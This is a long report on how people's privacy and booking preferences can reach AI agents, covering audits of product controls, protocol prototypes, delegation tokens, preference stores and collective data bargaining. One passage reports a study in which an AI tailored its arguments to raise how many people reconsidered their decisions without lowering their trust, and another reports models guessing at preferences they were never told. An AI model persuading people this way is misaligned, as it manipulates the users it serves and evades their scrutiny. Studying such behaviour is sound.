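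This default depends on the task having clear boundaries, which requests in natural language rarely do. A travel company could argue that "find me a nice hotel" requires looking at her past trips, and perhaps her income. Kochar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to work out which data such a request needs. They also complain that companies define purposes as broadly as "improving services". Tying the limit to the user's task is better, since she chooses the task, but a company could still interpret the task broadly.

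The list covers only future use, so it doesn't include requests to delete data the hotel already holds. Yet deletion was the control the researchers found in the most products.

### What companies offer now

To see which of these choices people already have, Kochar and colleagues examined the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies and two more developers of popular chatbots. Of these 22 companies, 18 had suitable products, 30 in all, including ChatGPT, Gemini, several versions of Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. In October 2026 the team used an AI model to collect privacy policies, help pages and developer documents, then checked every page by hand. They found 788 settings and actions, of which 567 fitted their five categories.

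| Control | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Limit which apps, sites and files an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before an agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Choose which connected services and third parties receive data | 18 of 30 |
| Opt out of sale or sharing for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 |
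| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 |

The totals differ because some controls don't apply to some products. Companies offer more control over what an agent does than over what they do with the data afterwards. They have good reason to offer control over the agent, since a customer who can't stop it from deleting files will probably stop using it. Companies lose something when customers opt out of advertising or product analysis, and customers are less likely to notice if that option is missing. A few of the gaps may be harmless, because a company that never sells data has less need to let customers opt out of sales.

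Where a control exists, people often can't tell whether it is already on. Only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default, and among those that require a request to the company, only 19% did. Some controls are also weaker than their names suggest. Claude keeps "incognito" chats for 30 days, Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours. Kochar and colleagues' standard would require a company to discard the data once it is no longer needed for the task.

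The audit's researchers studied documents and didn't check whether switching a setting off stops the practice, so a company that documents its controls well but ignores them would have scored highly. They may also have missed settings that appear only after a login, under a business contract or outside the United States. Documentation is still a fair test of what users can find out, because few people will use a control that appears nowhere in a company's help pages.

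The 30 products have 788 settings in total, an average of about 26 each. Someone who uses three of them has almost 80 settings to look through, and another set when she switches to a fourth. Her choices reach the hotel's agent only if the product passes them on. Kochar and colleagues worry that a longer list of controls could tire people out, as cookie banners did, and they leave the design of a simpler interface to later research.

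### Three prototypes

The same team built eight prototypes to test whether existing protocols can carry such preferences. They used the Global Privacy Control signal as their example and put it in the metadata of MCP and A2A messages.

In one prototype, a user asks for help with a five-day trip to Japan. The orchestrator sends the request to a search agent, which searches the web and passes the results to a second agent that writes the itinerary. Every A2A message and MCP call includes the preference. The MCP server then refuses to save the trip to the user's profile, log the interaction or read earlier conversations. Without the preference, it saves the trip and keeps the log. The user gets the same itinerary in both cases.

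A second prototype researches the iPhone 17 across eight technology publishers at once. The agent attaches the user's preference to each query, and publishers that honour it stop logging. But all the queries pass through software run by the AI model's provider, and that software still records which publishers the agent consulted, in what order and with what questions. This log reveals more than any publisher's could, because each publisher receives only one of the eight queries. If the provider also records the opt-out, it has one more fact about the user. A preference addressed only to the final recipients therefore does little to limit logging by the companies in between.

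The third example is close to what the illustrator wants. An agent books a weekend trip, which involves searching for flights, holding a hotel room, buying a nonrefundable ticket and sending passport details to the airline. The platform adds two actions of its own, fare tracking and a newsletter subscription. For each type of action, the user decides whether the agent may go ahead or must ask. The agent asks about anything she hasn't mentioned and declines the action if she doesn't answer. If she has set no preferences at all, the platform treats its own defaults as consent, and four of the six actions happen without her approval.

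An approval also has to apply to what the agent finally does. Kochar and colleagues recommend that separate software compare the final request with a record of what the user approved, and that the AI model be unable to write that record. If the illustrator approves a ticket for $300 and the price rises to $420 before the agent pays, the request no longer matches the record and the agent must ask again. If the connection fails during payment, the software must find out whether the first purchase went through before trying again.

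The prototypes show that the messages have room for preferences and that, in these examples, people lose little by using them, but not whether companies would take part. The server that didn't save the trip to Japan followed the preference because the researchers had programmed it to. A travel company that earns money from customer profiles would have to give up some of that money to do the same. Do Not Track had the same problem.

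How far a person can rely on a preference also depends on where it takes effect. The illustrator can check that an agent running on her own computer kept no record of the session, but she has to trust the company if its servers complete the purchase overnight. The travel-booking controls are the easiest to rely on, because the orchestrator stops before anything leaves her side. Instructions about later use are the weakest, since a recipient can confirm receipt and then ignore them. Sending less data is often safest, and Kochar and colleagues would rely on preferences only for data that an agent must disclose to do the task.

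### Permissions that get narrower

Another approach is to limit what the later agents can do. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. A privacy preference in a metadata field is a hint. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that agents need something closer to a contract, which they call authenticated delegation.

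Their proposal builds on OAuth, the system behind buttons that let one app use an account on another. Suppose the illustrator lets her orchestrator use her calendar:

1. She logs in to the calendar service and approves limited access, such as reading dates but not the names of appointments.
2. An authorisation server issues a token, a digital pass that specifies this limit.
3. The orchestrator presents the token with each request.
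4. The calendar service checks the token and refuses anything outside the limit.

South and colleagues propose extending such tokens to identify the agent as well as the user who authorised it. The calendar service could then tell whether the illustrator or her software had made the request, and someone investigating a mistake could trace it to the right agent.

In a chain, each agent may pass on some or all of its permissions but may not add any, a principle *AI Identity* (2026) calls scope attenuation. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the illustrator allows her orchestrator, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets the travel agent and the hotel's agent receive, then *P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂. She might let the orchestrator read her calendar and spend up to $800. The orchestrator could let the travel agent spend up to $500 without access to the calendar, and the travel agent could let the hotel's agent charge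 up to $300, but neither could raise its own limit.

Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, achieve this with a chain of codes. The issuer uses a secret key *k* to compute a code *s*₀ for the original token. When the orchestrator adds a limit *c*₁, such as "at most $500", it computes

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

and passes on *c*₁ and *s*₁ but keeps *s*₀. HMAC is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The travel agent can add a second limit in the same way, using *s*₁ as the key. It can't remove the first, because it would need *s*₀ to produce a valid code without it. The issuer knows *k*, so it can recompute the whole series and reject a token that someone has altered.

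If the travel agent omits the token, the booking service refuses the request. But if it omits the illustrator's privacy preference, the request goes through as usual, and the hotel doesn't know that anything is missing.

But a token controls access, and most of the illustrator's privacy wishes concern what happens to her data afterwards. Once the hotel's agent has her passport number, no token can stop the hotel from storing or selling it. Delegation works for the autonomy category and much of the persistence category, since a permission can expire or the user can withdraw it. It also helps with collection, because an agent can't record a calendar it can't open. For advertising, profiling and AI training, she still depends on the recipient being willing or legally required to honour her preferences.

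The limits can also be wrong from the start. South and colleagues suggest that people could state them in ordinary language and let software translate them into permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the initial choice of permissions may depend on a model, while cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding them. If the model interprets "somewhere reasonable" as a limit of $2,000 a night, every agent in the chain will apply that limit, even though the illustrator never meant to set it.

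Existing systems don't yet handle long chains well. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities that would work across MCP and A2A, identifies three problems with OAuth. Each organisation needs its own authorisation server, and servers can't check one another's tokens unless the organisations have arranged it beforehand. When an agent exchanges its token for a new one, the new token contains no record of the original chain. Only the server can narrow a permission, so an agent can't narrow one when it hands over part of a task. Macaroons solve the last problem, but they work best where all the services that check them trust one another, which an airline and a rival booking site may not.

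As a shortcut, some developers let an agent reuse the user's token or give it a key with broad access. *AI Identity* warns that both practices destroy accountability, because nobody can tell afterwards which agent acted or what the user had allowed.

Several groups have proposed replacements. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require services to validate the entire chain and recommends time limits on each delegation. A draft on the IETF's website would carry the user's identity and permissions along a chain of A2A calls. None is yet the common standard, and *AI Identity* reports that the lack of a shared format for delegation chains is holding back adoption by businesses.

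Authenticated delegation can also work against privacy. A chain that proves who authorised each step may reveal more about the illustrator than the hotel's agent needs to know, and Kochar and colleagues' collection category would limit the record of her agents' actions. A token could instead prove that an authorised customer made the request without naming her. Somebody would then have to hold her identity so that investigators could recover it after a dispute.

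*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of South and colleagues' paper, describes a single server where a user sets rules that apply automatically to all of her agents. The illustrator could then raise her spending limit once rather than in every product. The rules would govern only agents that act for her, so she would still have to send the hotel's agent a separate instruction about her data.

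### Proposals for a standard field

Kochar and colleagues report that existing agent protocols have no fields for privacy preferences, which is why they had to design their own. This is true of the core of MCP and A2A, but there is an exception in online shopping. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google helped create, lets AI agents buy things from shops. UCP's *Buyer Consent Extension* (2026), released in April, adds up to four yes-or-no answers to a purchase. The illustrator's agent could send:

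```
"consent": {
  "analytics": false,
  "preferences": true,
  "marketing": false,
  "sale_of_data": false
}
```

The shop may then remember her preferences, but she hasn't agreed to analytics, marketing or the sale of her data. The extension communicates her answers but doesn't enforce them. If she gives no answer, the shop applies its own default. The extension's list of data uses doesn't include AI training.

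A newer draft of UCP's *Buyer Consent Extension* records who made each consent choice. The label "business" marks the shop's default, and "platform" marks a buyer's decision relayed by her agent. An agent may use "platform" only if the buyer has stated a preference, which would avoid repeating the dispute over Do Not Track signals that a browser sent by default.

The draft also forbids an agent from presenting the buyer's decision for one shop as her decision for another, but it allows general preferences to apply everywhere. The illustrator could tell her agent once that no shop may sell her data, and the agent could give that answer at every checkout. This is the closest any of the proposals for agents comes to letting one instruction reach many companies.

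Its main weakness is that the shop writes the questions. An agent may answer only about uses that the shop has listed, and the shop must ignore anything else. The illustrator can't refuse AI training at a shop that doesn't ask about it, and a shop has little reason to invite a refusal by asking. The extension also covers only the step between the buyer's agent and the shop. The shop's own policies and the law govern what it does afterward.

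By March 2026, MCP's developers had five open proposals for new labels on tools, including a draft from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. These labels would help an agent recognise, for example, that a tool handles private data, but they describe the tool or its output, not what the user wants. An MCP working group is also standardising interceptors, which are control points that can inspect, change or block messages. If MCP had an agreed way to write preferences, an interceptor could check them before any data left the orchestrator.

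Adding such an entry has a precedent. Developers already used "_meta" to carry codes that let them trace a request through several systems, and MCP's maintainers then reserved names for those codes. The maintainers advise anyone with a new idea to do the same, trying a private entry in real products before proposing a standard. Kochar and colleagues have published code that could serve as a starting point, but a trial would need both the companies sending the message and those receiving it to take part.

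Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all use MCP in their own products, so a few companies could spread a preference entry widely, as they may do for the training token in robots.txt. A2A is less common, and only five of the 22 audited companies use it in their own products, but it handles the hand-offs where the user can no longer track her data. If only MCP had a preference field, the calendar and booking systems would receive the illustrator's preferences but the hotel's agent would not.

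## How fully can a person state their preferences for an AI to act on?

When the illustrator refuses AI training, she answers a single question, and the recipient can record her preference as allowed, disallowed or unknown. An agent that books her a hotel has to weigh price, location, noise and cancellation terms for rooms she has never seen. Even ten hotels can be ranked in 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways. Agent protocols could pass her instructions along a chain of agents, but only the ones she has managed to state.

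Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may choose a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have refused but didn't think to rule out. Nobody can list every such condition in advance, so an agent might do better to learn from a person's earlier choices.

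### Written instructions or past choices

Ellis and Huang compared the two methods in an online experiment with American adults, and analysed the results of 267 of them. Each person:

1. chose between two lotteries 13 times;
2. wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf, and could look back at their own choices while writing;
3. decided whether an agent should act on their choices or on their instructions;
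4. made 13 new choices.

One randomly drawn decision paid a real bonus, and an AI might have made that decision, so people had a reason to write useful instructions. The researchers excluded anyone who pasted text into their instructions, because a chatbot might have written it.

They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to predict each person's new choices.

| What Claude received | Share of new choices it predicted correctly |
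|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude had written from those choices | 73% |

Claude scored higher with a person's past choices than with their written instructions, but by less than half a question out of 13 for the average person. The difference looks larger relative to the 65% that Claude scored with no information, since the choices added nine points and the instructions six. Claude did as well with two past choices as with the written instructions, as long as those choices came from the harder questions. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices scored 75%, so Claude was probably using most of the information in them.

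The last row of the table suggests that written instructions can convey almost as much as choices, but that people find such instructions hard to write. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. An assistant could therefore draft a description of the illustrator's preferences from her past bookings and let her correct it. The quality of the draft matters, though, because instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own.

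Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage among people who depart from expected utility theory, the standard model of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might take a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Dividing both chances in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so the theory predicts that someone who prefers the $30 option in the first will also prefer it in the second. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from the theory have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

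People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

The researchers also gave an agent both the choices and the instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A person who sends the same information to two companies' agents may therefore get different decisions. The researchers did not measure whether having both sources made the models more accurate.

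Past choices are probably less useful outside the laboratory. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, but the illustrator may have stayed in cheap hotels only because her clients were paying. Past behaviour is an even worse guide to usage preferences. She posted her sketches on Instagram, which a developer could take to mean that she doesn't mind what happens to them. She has to state her refusal of AI training because she has never had a choice that would reveal it.

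### What an incomplete ranking settles

Suppose the illustrator tells her agent that she prefers hotel A to hotel B, and doesn't mention hotel C. Leaving ties aside, three rankings fit what she said: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. The agent can rely on whatever is true in all three.

| Hotels with rooms | What follows from "A over B" |
|---|---|
| A and B | Choose A |
| A and C | Nothing |
| B and C | Nothing |
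| A, B and C | Don't choose B; either A or C could be her favourite |

A is her favourite in two of the three rankings, so if the agent assumes that they are equally likely, there is a two-in-three chance that she likes A best. That may be good enough for a reservation she can cancel, but not for a nonrefundable one. When all three hotels have rooms, the agent should ask her to compare A with C, because either answer identifies her favourite. If it asks about B and C instead and she prefers C, it still won't know whether she prefers C to A.

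Even if the agent knows that she prefers A to B, it doesn't know whether she finds either acceptable, how much more she would pay for A, or whether it may book without asking her.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether AI models notice such gaps. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b people's rankings of up to 200 items and asked questions about them, some of which had no answer. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

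In one task, similar to the hotel example, the model had to rank four items, two of which were missing from the person's list, so the correct response was to rank only the other two. Three of the models never did this, and Gemini did it at most 20% of the time. They usually ranked all four, even though the question ended with "if known".

In another task, the models compared bundles of ranked items. If the illustrator ranks four hotel features, her ranking doesn't show whether a hotel with her first and fourth choices is better than one with her second and third. In the main tests of such pairs, at most 20% of the models' answers were that the better bundle couldn't be determined. The models nearly always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained about 20. An agent that chose this way would book her a quiet room with nothing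 else she wants, and she might never learn that it had guessed.

In a third task, the models read 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to work out whether a person preferred one item to another. Sometimes a chain of nine comparisons gave the answer, and sometimes no chain existed. The researchers asked this first as an open-ended question and then as a multiple-choice question with the option "not enough information to decide".

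| Model | No answer exists: correct, open question | No answer exists: correct, multiple choice | Answer exists: correct, open question | Answer exists: correct, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

With the extra option, Claude stopped guessing, but it then chose that option in most cases where an answer existed. GPT-5.2 often gave up before finding the chain, although it looks careful in the first column. An assistant that behaved like this would keep asking the illustrator about things she had already told it.

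Hosseini and colleagues marked a definite answer wrong even if the model stated the assumption behind it. That is too strict for a booking assistant, since a user who sees the assumption can correct it. But when the researchers gave credit for stated assumptions in the bundle task, no model's score rose by more than 17 points, because the models usually didn't state their assumptions.

Letting the models write and run code didn't help with missing preferences, because they built the same assumptions into their programs. Yet ordinary algorithms can answer every question in the study quickly. It would probably be safer for a company to write a check for this once, as separate software that looks for a chain of stated preferences and asks the user when it finds none, than to rely on a model to detect a missing preference.

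### Stores that the user controls

After the illustrator has described her preferences to one assistant, she has to describe them again to the next. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Human Context Protocol (HCP) that would let AI systems from different companies consult a store of preferences that she controls. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes a server that connects an AI application, such as ChatGPT, to whatever software holds the preferences. The server gives the AI model one tool to define how the preferences are organised, one to search them and one to update them.

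If the illustrator asked a new assistant to book a hotel in Porto, it could search the store and find that she wants a quiet room and won't pay in advance. If she mentioned that she now travels with a dog, the assistant could add that to the store for the next AI to find. She could give an assistant access to her travel preferences but not her medical ones, and withdraw that access later.

The Stanford lab is developing HCP with Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. The lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) makes the wider case for such stores. It uses material prepared for a workshop organised by the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Amazon's cloud business and Stanford's AI institute. Organising the workshop doesn't commit any of them to the protocol. Shah and colleagues have a working prototype, but the lab still lists as a goal a reference implementation that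 other developers could copy. No large AI company appears to have adopted HCP.

Established companies have a reason not to support a portable store of preferences, since it would let a customer leave without losing what her assistant has learned about her habits over several years. New companies have more to gain from one, but they would need to agree on a format. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, note that developers had already built memory servers for the Model Context Protocol without any standard for what the servers should expose or how consent should work.

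### Privacy terms as a contract

IEEE, an international association of engineers that publishes technical standards, has a narrower and more legal solution. The standard that IEEE (2026) published in January, numbered 7012 and nicknamed MyTerms, reverses the usual arrangement in which a company writes the terms and the customer clicks "agree":

1. The illustrator chooses one or more standard agreements from a public list.
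2. Her software agent offers them to a company.
3. The company accepts one or declines.
4. If it accepts, both sides sign electronically and keep identical copies.

A neutral organisation that isn't a business keeps the list of agreements, much as Creative Commons offers a few standard copyright licences. Under the standard, the list should have as few agreements as possible, each written in plain language, legal language and a form that software can read. The standard excludes bargaining over individual terms. The illustrator could therefore offer a ban on tracking, but not a detailed account of the hotels she likes.

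Californian law requires some businesses to honour Global Privacy Control, so IEEE's criticism that website operators can choose to ignore its requests is wrong for those businesses. A MyTerms contract binds only companies that choose to sign it. If a company did sign, the illustrator would have a signed record to use in a dispute, which no metadata field gives her. She would still have to discover the breach and probably pay a lawyer.

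The terms can also cover one-time contributions of data, such as for AI training, according to *MyTerms*, a news summary of the standard. The standard's own front matter states its refusal of AI training in ordinary English, a form of refusal that the Hamburg court did not accept from a picture agency.

Companies have barely begun to use MyTerms, if at all. Customer Commons, the nonprofit that nicknamed the standard and campaigned for it, is now working with the data rights group MyData Global and others to get it adopted, according to IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap*. *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026) is a draft of technical rules for hosting, signing and auditing the contracts, but that version was set to expire on 21 November 2026.

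### What a detailed profile reveals

More detail makes a store like HCP more useful to its user, but it also makes any copy more useful to the company that made it. If a hotel's agent can see that the illustrator would pay up to $300 for a quiet room, the hotel has little reason to offer her the room for $220.

A company could also use the profile to persuade her. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tailored its arguments to people's circumstances while keeping its recommendation and evidence the same. The share of people who reconsidered their decision rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, but their ratings of the AI, including how much they trusted it, did not detectably change. User complaints would therefore be a poor way to find out which companies were misusing profiles.

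Limiting each company to part of the profile would help, unless companies pooled what they had read. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) suggests a safer arrangement, in which a person keeps her data, private by default, and services come to her. Hotels could send their offers to the illustrator's own agent, which would compare them with her preferences and send back only a booking, so the hotels would never see her price limit.

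But a booking also reveals some of a person's preferences. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two well-chosen decisions predicted people's behaviour as well as the short instructions they had written themselves. Choosing a hotel is more complicated than choosing between the experiment's lotteries, but a travel company that handles all of the illustrator's trips could still learn much of what she had kept from it.

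### Preferences without reasons

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong thing to store. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ranking mixes what people value with impulse, addiction and social pressure. If someone repeatedly puts work before friends, the record looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of her boss. The record also leaves out her reasons, so an AI can't tell how to apply it to a new situation.

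Writing preferences in ordinary language, as HCP would, doesn't fully solve this. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI instructed to be helpful. If a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, it could help the student pass by answering or help the student learn by refusing, and the instruction doesn't specify which. They would rather record values in a structured form, for example as what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. If a user asked for help with her health, an assistant might find out that she cares more about energy and enjoyment than about living as long as possible.

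Reasons would help the illustrator's agent. If she tells it only that she avoids nonrefundable tickets, it may still book a prepaid hotel. Adding that her clients often move deadlines would let it infer that she needs to be able to cancel both bookings.

An AI system can act on many preferences without knowing the reasons for them. A hotel doesn't need to know why a guest objects to the sale of her data, and a developer doesn't need to know an artist's philosophy of art to leave her drawings out of a training set. Asking for reasons would put more private information in the profile, and it could let a company argue that a refusal didn't reflect the person's deeper values. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative is "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. For now, the sensible compromise is to let people attach a reason to an instruction when they want an agent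 to generalise from it, and to honour a refusal that comes without one.

### Preferences that change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object to treating preferences as fixed. People's preferences change with age, mood and circumstances, and a person may plan to save money next month but spend it when the time comes. Asking about a preference can also change the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. After choosing between two things, people often come to like the chosen one more, especially if they had no firm preference before.

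A stored profile could therefore be out of date or partly created by the systems that read it. Suppose the illustrator has no strong views on hotels and accepts an assistant's suggestion of a boutique hotel. The assistant records that she likes boutique hotels, the next assistant suggests more of them, and each booking seems to confirm the entry. A shared profile would spread one assistant's influence to every company's assistant, whereas separate records would largely confine it to one company.

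Better records can reduce the problem. me.md, an open-source format for user-owned memory files, has rules for recording who changed an entry and with what approval, and for deleting it. A store could also mark whether the illustrator volunteered a preference or accepted a suggestion, give entries an expiry date, and have agents check old ones before an expensive or irreversible decision. These measures wouldn't detect a preference that she sincerely states after months of persuasion.

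Doing without a store wouldn't protect the illustrator from this influence either. Companies already infer what people want from their behaviour, which the companies' own recommendations help to shape, and users often can't see or correct these inferences. In her own store, she could at least find the entry about boutique hotels and delete it.

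## What does a group gain by bargaining with AI companies together, and who may speak for it?

An AI developer loses almost nothing if one illustrator withdraws her drawings, so it has little reason to negotiate with her, however fully she states her preferences. If most illustrators withdrew their work at once, the developer might have to find out what they wanted.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users of AI should pool the information they produce and negotiate over its use through organisations that represent them.

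### Why one creator has little leverage

The argument starts from an old problem in economics. An investigation may cost a newspaper $20,000, but once the story appears, anyone can repeat its findings for almost nothing. Competition pushes prices towards the cost of one more copy, so the newspaper may never recover what it spent. Copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopolies have all kept people producing information, either by limiting copying or by paying for the work another way.

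Vincent and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem worse, because copyright doesn't protect the facts and ideas in published work, and a model can find and reuse them. Everyone has access to the same public information, but the companies with the most money can do the most with it. In the paper's extreme scenario, a "capital singularity", a few owners, or even one, end up with most of the wealth and market power. That scenario is speculative, and the paper supports it with economic reasoning rather than experiments. The case for bargaining doesn't depend on it, because a developer with trillions of words can do without any one writer's work.

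A data intermediary is an organisation that negotiates the use of data on behalf of the people who created it. It could be a union, a trade association, a cooperative or a public body. Its members authorise it to license their work as a pool, and it controls access, agrees terms with developers and passes on any payment. Information now tends to be either private or open to everyone. Vincent and colleagues see this pool as a third option, open to developers only on agreed conditions.

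Those conditions can include limits on what a developer builds, reports on how it used the data, and future payments. An agreement can therefore express wishes that a string like "train-ai=n" can't. A guild of illustrators could permit training on condition that the model refuse to imitate its members, even though copyright doesn't protect style. That would give the illustrator only part of what she wants, because she thinks no model should imitate any living artist, and the condition would bind only developers that signed and protect only the guild's members.

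### The arithmetic of leaving together

Suppose that 10,000 creators each supply the same amount of data, and that a model's value to its developer is

*V* = 100 × √*s*

where *s* is the share of the data the developer can use. With all the data, the model is worth 100.

| Creators who leave | Value the developer loses | Loss per creator who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 5.1 | 0.0051 |
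| 6,000 (60%) | 36.8 | 0.0061 |
| 9,000 (90%) | 68.4 | 0.0076 |
| 10,000 (all) | 100 | 0.01 |

A creator who leaves with everyone else therefore has twice the leverage of one who leaves alone, because data has diminishing returns. The more data a model already has, the less any addition improves it, so one person's departure removes only the least valuable part. If the developer dealt with each creator separately and paid her no more than it would lose if she alone left, it would pay at most 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 in total for data worth 100 to it.

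Without diminishing returns, this advantage disappears. If the value were simply 100 × *s*, the developer would lose 0.01 with each departure, whether people left alone or together. A group would still save everyone a lot of paperwork, but each member would have no more leverage than they would alone.

If returns diminish faster, creators gain more by acting together, but nearly all of them have to join. With *V* = 100 × *s*^0.1, the developer loses only 0.001 if one person leaves but still loses 0.01 per person if everyone does, so acting together multiplies their leverage by ten. But if 60% leave, the developer loses only 8.8. Large models probably resemble this second curve more than the first, since another million web pages adds little to a model that has already learned from billions. An intermediary that represents half of a profession may therefore have far less than half of the possible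 leverage.

These figures are also the most a developer would pay to avoid a walkout. The actual price could be lower, because it also depends on what the creators would lose by walking away.

Substitutes reduce the developer's loss. If free sources could replace a quarter of the data, the developer would lose 19.4 instead of 36.8 when 60% of the creators leave, and 50 instead of 100 when all of them leave. Vincent's *Data Leverage Newsletter* gives an example in *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*. Some writers form a collective and start to negotiate, and then a well-meaning research group publishes textbooks on the same subjects under an open licence. The price of the writers' work could fall to zero.

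A developer may also have the data already. If it holds copies of 90% and the creators can withhold only the remaining tenth, it loses 5.1 when they all walk out. The Data Leverage Newsletter therefore advises collectives to sell a continuing supply of data that they can cut off. News suits this strategy because chatbots keep needing new articles. Deals seem to be moving in this direction. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) presents a log of AI licensing deals, kept by Rob Kelly, in which training is becoming less common. The illustrator's old drawings give her much less of this leverage.

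Finally, a company may refuse to bargain. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. An AI developer can also keep using the material and defend itself in court.

The newsletter suggests that many developers would nonetheless benefit from clear rules, since they sell text that competitors can copy to train cheaper models. In its invented example, a company stands to lose $5 billion in contracts to a copied model. Supporting rules that stopped the copying would leave it $2 billion ahead, even after paying the $3 billion for data that the same rules would require. But a company would prefer to protect its own output without paying for data. It can forbid customers to train competing models on its output and still argue in court that it needs no permission to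 train on theirs.

### Legal and technical obstacles

Vincent and colleagues consider competition law perhaps the most basic obstacle. Independent sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel, and the fear of prosecution may stop creators from organising. They ask regulators to publish a "safe harbor" stating which joint negotiations they will not treat as illegal. American law already lets employees bargain through a union, but that exemption generally doesn't cover freelancers such as the illustrator. Australia offers a simple model for them. Since 2021, its competition authority has let businesses with turnover below A$10 million bargain collectively after filing a short notice.

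A group also needs to estimate what its data are worth. The most direct test is to train one model with the data and another without them, then compare the two. In a hypothetical example from the newsletter, a journalists' collective learns from such a test that news improves a model's answers about current events by 15%. The result depends on the questions used, since the same articles might not improve the model's mathematics at all. Few groups could afford to run this test on a full-sized model, so the buyer usually knows more about the value of the data than the seller does. The newsletter proposes that public laboratories share their results, much as the US agriculture department publishes crop prices.

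The remaining obstacle is a lack of tools. An intermediary needs software that tracks where data came from and lets buyers inspect the data before paying, and its members need a simple way to decide what to pool. The intermediary also has to block unlicensed access, because buyers have little reason to pay for a newspaper's archive if they can get it from a scraper. Collective bargaining therefore depends on the same crawler rules and network blocks that individual site owners use.

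### What groups have obtained so far

Large publishers often negotiate alone. OpenAI has about 20 licensing agreements with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Serena Dederding, of Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency, told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers, and that many creators can't yet reach this market. The collective arrangements below are meant to include more of these creators.

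| Arrangement | What it does | AI developers bound by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Licensing Collective, formerly the RSL Collective | Offers one licence for the content of all its members | One: Yahoo, for its answer tool Scout |
| SPUR | Sets common standards for publishers' own deals | None; it doesn't sell licences |
| DPCMO, Denmark | Negotiates for almost all Danish news publishers | One: ProRata |
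| OpenMined and RadicalxChange prototype | Pools news content through software | None named |
| Copyright Licensing Agency, UK | Plans an opt-in licence for text | None publicly named |
| STIM, Sweden | Offers a licence for music | One start-up, Songfox, at launch |
| Writers Guild of America contract of 2023 | Sets minimum terms for film and television writers | More than 350 employers, but none in its role as a model developer |

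Really Simple Licensing (RSL) began in 2025 as a file format and a collective. A site owner adds a "License:" line to robots.txt that links to a file of terms, which can differ by use, type of user and country. An owner who chooses the collective's standard terms can ask for royalties or for links back to the site, as RSL Collective's *Collective License* explains. The format lets an owner write "yes, if you pay", which the IETF's vocabulary can't express. But posting a price doesn't oblige anyone to pay it, and in late 2025 Digiday reported that AI companies had yet to comply with the standard.

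The collective tries to turn posted terms into contracts. John Boyden, RSL's head of partnerships, says a developer could make one agreement instead of 100,000 (Veseling, 2026, *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*). Joining is free, and a publisher may leave the next month or sell the same content separately. These easy terms attract members but weaken the collective's bargaining position. A developer can buy from the few members it needs most and ignore the rest, and the collective can't credibly threaten to withhold the work of members who are free to leave.

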